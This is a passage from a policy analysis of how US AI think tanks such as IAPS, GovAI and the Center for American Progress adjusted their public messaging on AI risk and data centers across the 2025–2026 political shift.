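Data & Society has been less careful to avoid partisanship than GovAI or IAPS. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, its executive director, Janet Haven (2026), calls the Republican administration "increasingly authoritarian" and urges Democrats to protect people and support public science. She also says both parties have long given in to the technology industry. Rights groups had little influence on this White House, so they risked less by speaking plainly than IAPS would have. Speaking plainly could hurt them more if Republicans win in 2028.

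The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) warns against an alliance of left-wing and right-wing populists who would halt data centers or pause AI development. It offers moderates in both parties an agenda of faster adoption, more money for AI safety research, and rules to make data centers pay their fair share of electricity costs. The center had already accepted some federal rules for frontier models, but its emphasis on electricity costs looks like a new attempt to win over Democrats.

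### Where each party is divided

Americans' views of AI differ little by party. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI.

Politicians are divided in a similar way. Many progressives want to stop data centers, but the Center for Data Innovation notes that the Democratic governors of Massachusetts and Michigan have resisted blanket opposition to them. Among Republicans, populists worry about jobs, children and corporate power, while the White House works closely with AI companies. The socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon have joined forces in a "pro-human" movement.

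The clearest votes were on local ballot measures. Gage counts 41 measures on data centers in ten states, and the industry lost 40 of them. Almost 20 were in Ohio, which Trump won comfortably in 2024, so opposition probably extends well beyond Democrats. Gage also cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Haven concludes that a majority took a stand against the industry, while Hashim doubts that AI decided many races. The exit poll cannot settle their disagreement, because voters can care about AI and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

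These divisions let an institute find allies on either side, but they also make it harder to predict whom a proposal will offend. For example, a plan to speed up permits for secure data centers could annoy Republicans in an Ohio township and please a Democratic governor.

### New topics or a trimmed message?

Institutes may have changed since 2025 because they found important new subjects, or because they avoided saying things that would lose them access. Automated AI research is the best evidence for the first explanation, because organizations with very different politics took up the subject. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Fist (2025) described the Institute for Progress as working to speed up science and steer technology in line with American values. A year later, the institute examined the AI company employees' warning that full automation was close and dangerous, and recommended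 that countries with national AI institutes work together on managing the risk and on ways to verify what others are doing. An institute that only wanted to please the White House would probably not have recommended international cooperation.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, had usually approached AI through privacy, workers' rights and discrimination, the issues it singled out in *CAP Commends Bipartisan Report on Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2026 it called for a joint select committee, a temporary body with members from both chambers, to deal with automated AI research. The center's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* describes the potential threat to the world as urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Safety institutes had studied the subject for years, and it has now reached the mainstream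 of one party.

In November, a senator also proposed a select committee on AI while Senate Democrats debated how to act quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Such a committee could bring together work that Congress now splits among many others. But established committees seldom give up their powers willingly, and a select committee that can only hold hearings might delay a bill. A Democratic political group has also begun working on how the party should answer voters' worries about AI in 2028, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

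There is also some evidence that organizations have softened their positions for political reasons. IAPS gave up little by wording its statements about the AI Safety Institute carefully, because a replacement could do the same work under another name. Its 2025 request for voluntary testing of models is harder to judge. IAPS may have thought voluntary testing was enough, or it may have wanted a legal requirement and decided not to ask for one.

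Private advice and internal drafts would help to tell these apart, but outsiders rarely see either. Public documents can understate what researchers want, as Jeff Alstott's unpublished licensing plan at RAND showed, and drafts would show whether managers removed recommendations for political reasons.

The new Congress will provide a more practical test of whether the organizations changed their views or withheld them. If IAPS asks Democrats for mandatory testing and cites new evidence about the models, it has probably changed its mind. If it cites only evidence it already had in 2025, it probably supported mandatory testing then but held back from saying so. GovAI's next annual report will offer similar evidence, especially if its introduction mentions the loss of human control again.

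So far, the documents suggest that the institutes changed their language more than their research. This is a fairly common response to a new government, but it can mislead readers. An official who had read only IAPS's 2025 comment would have thought the institute was mainly worried about China.
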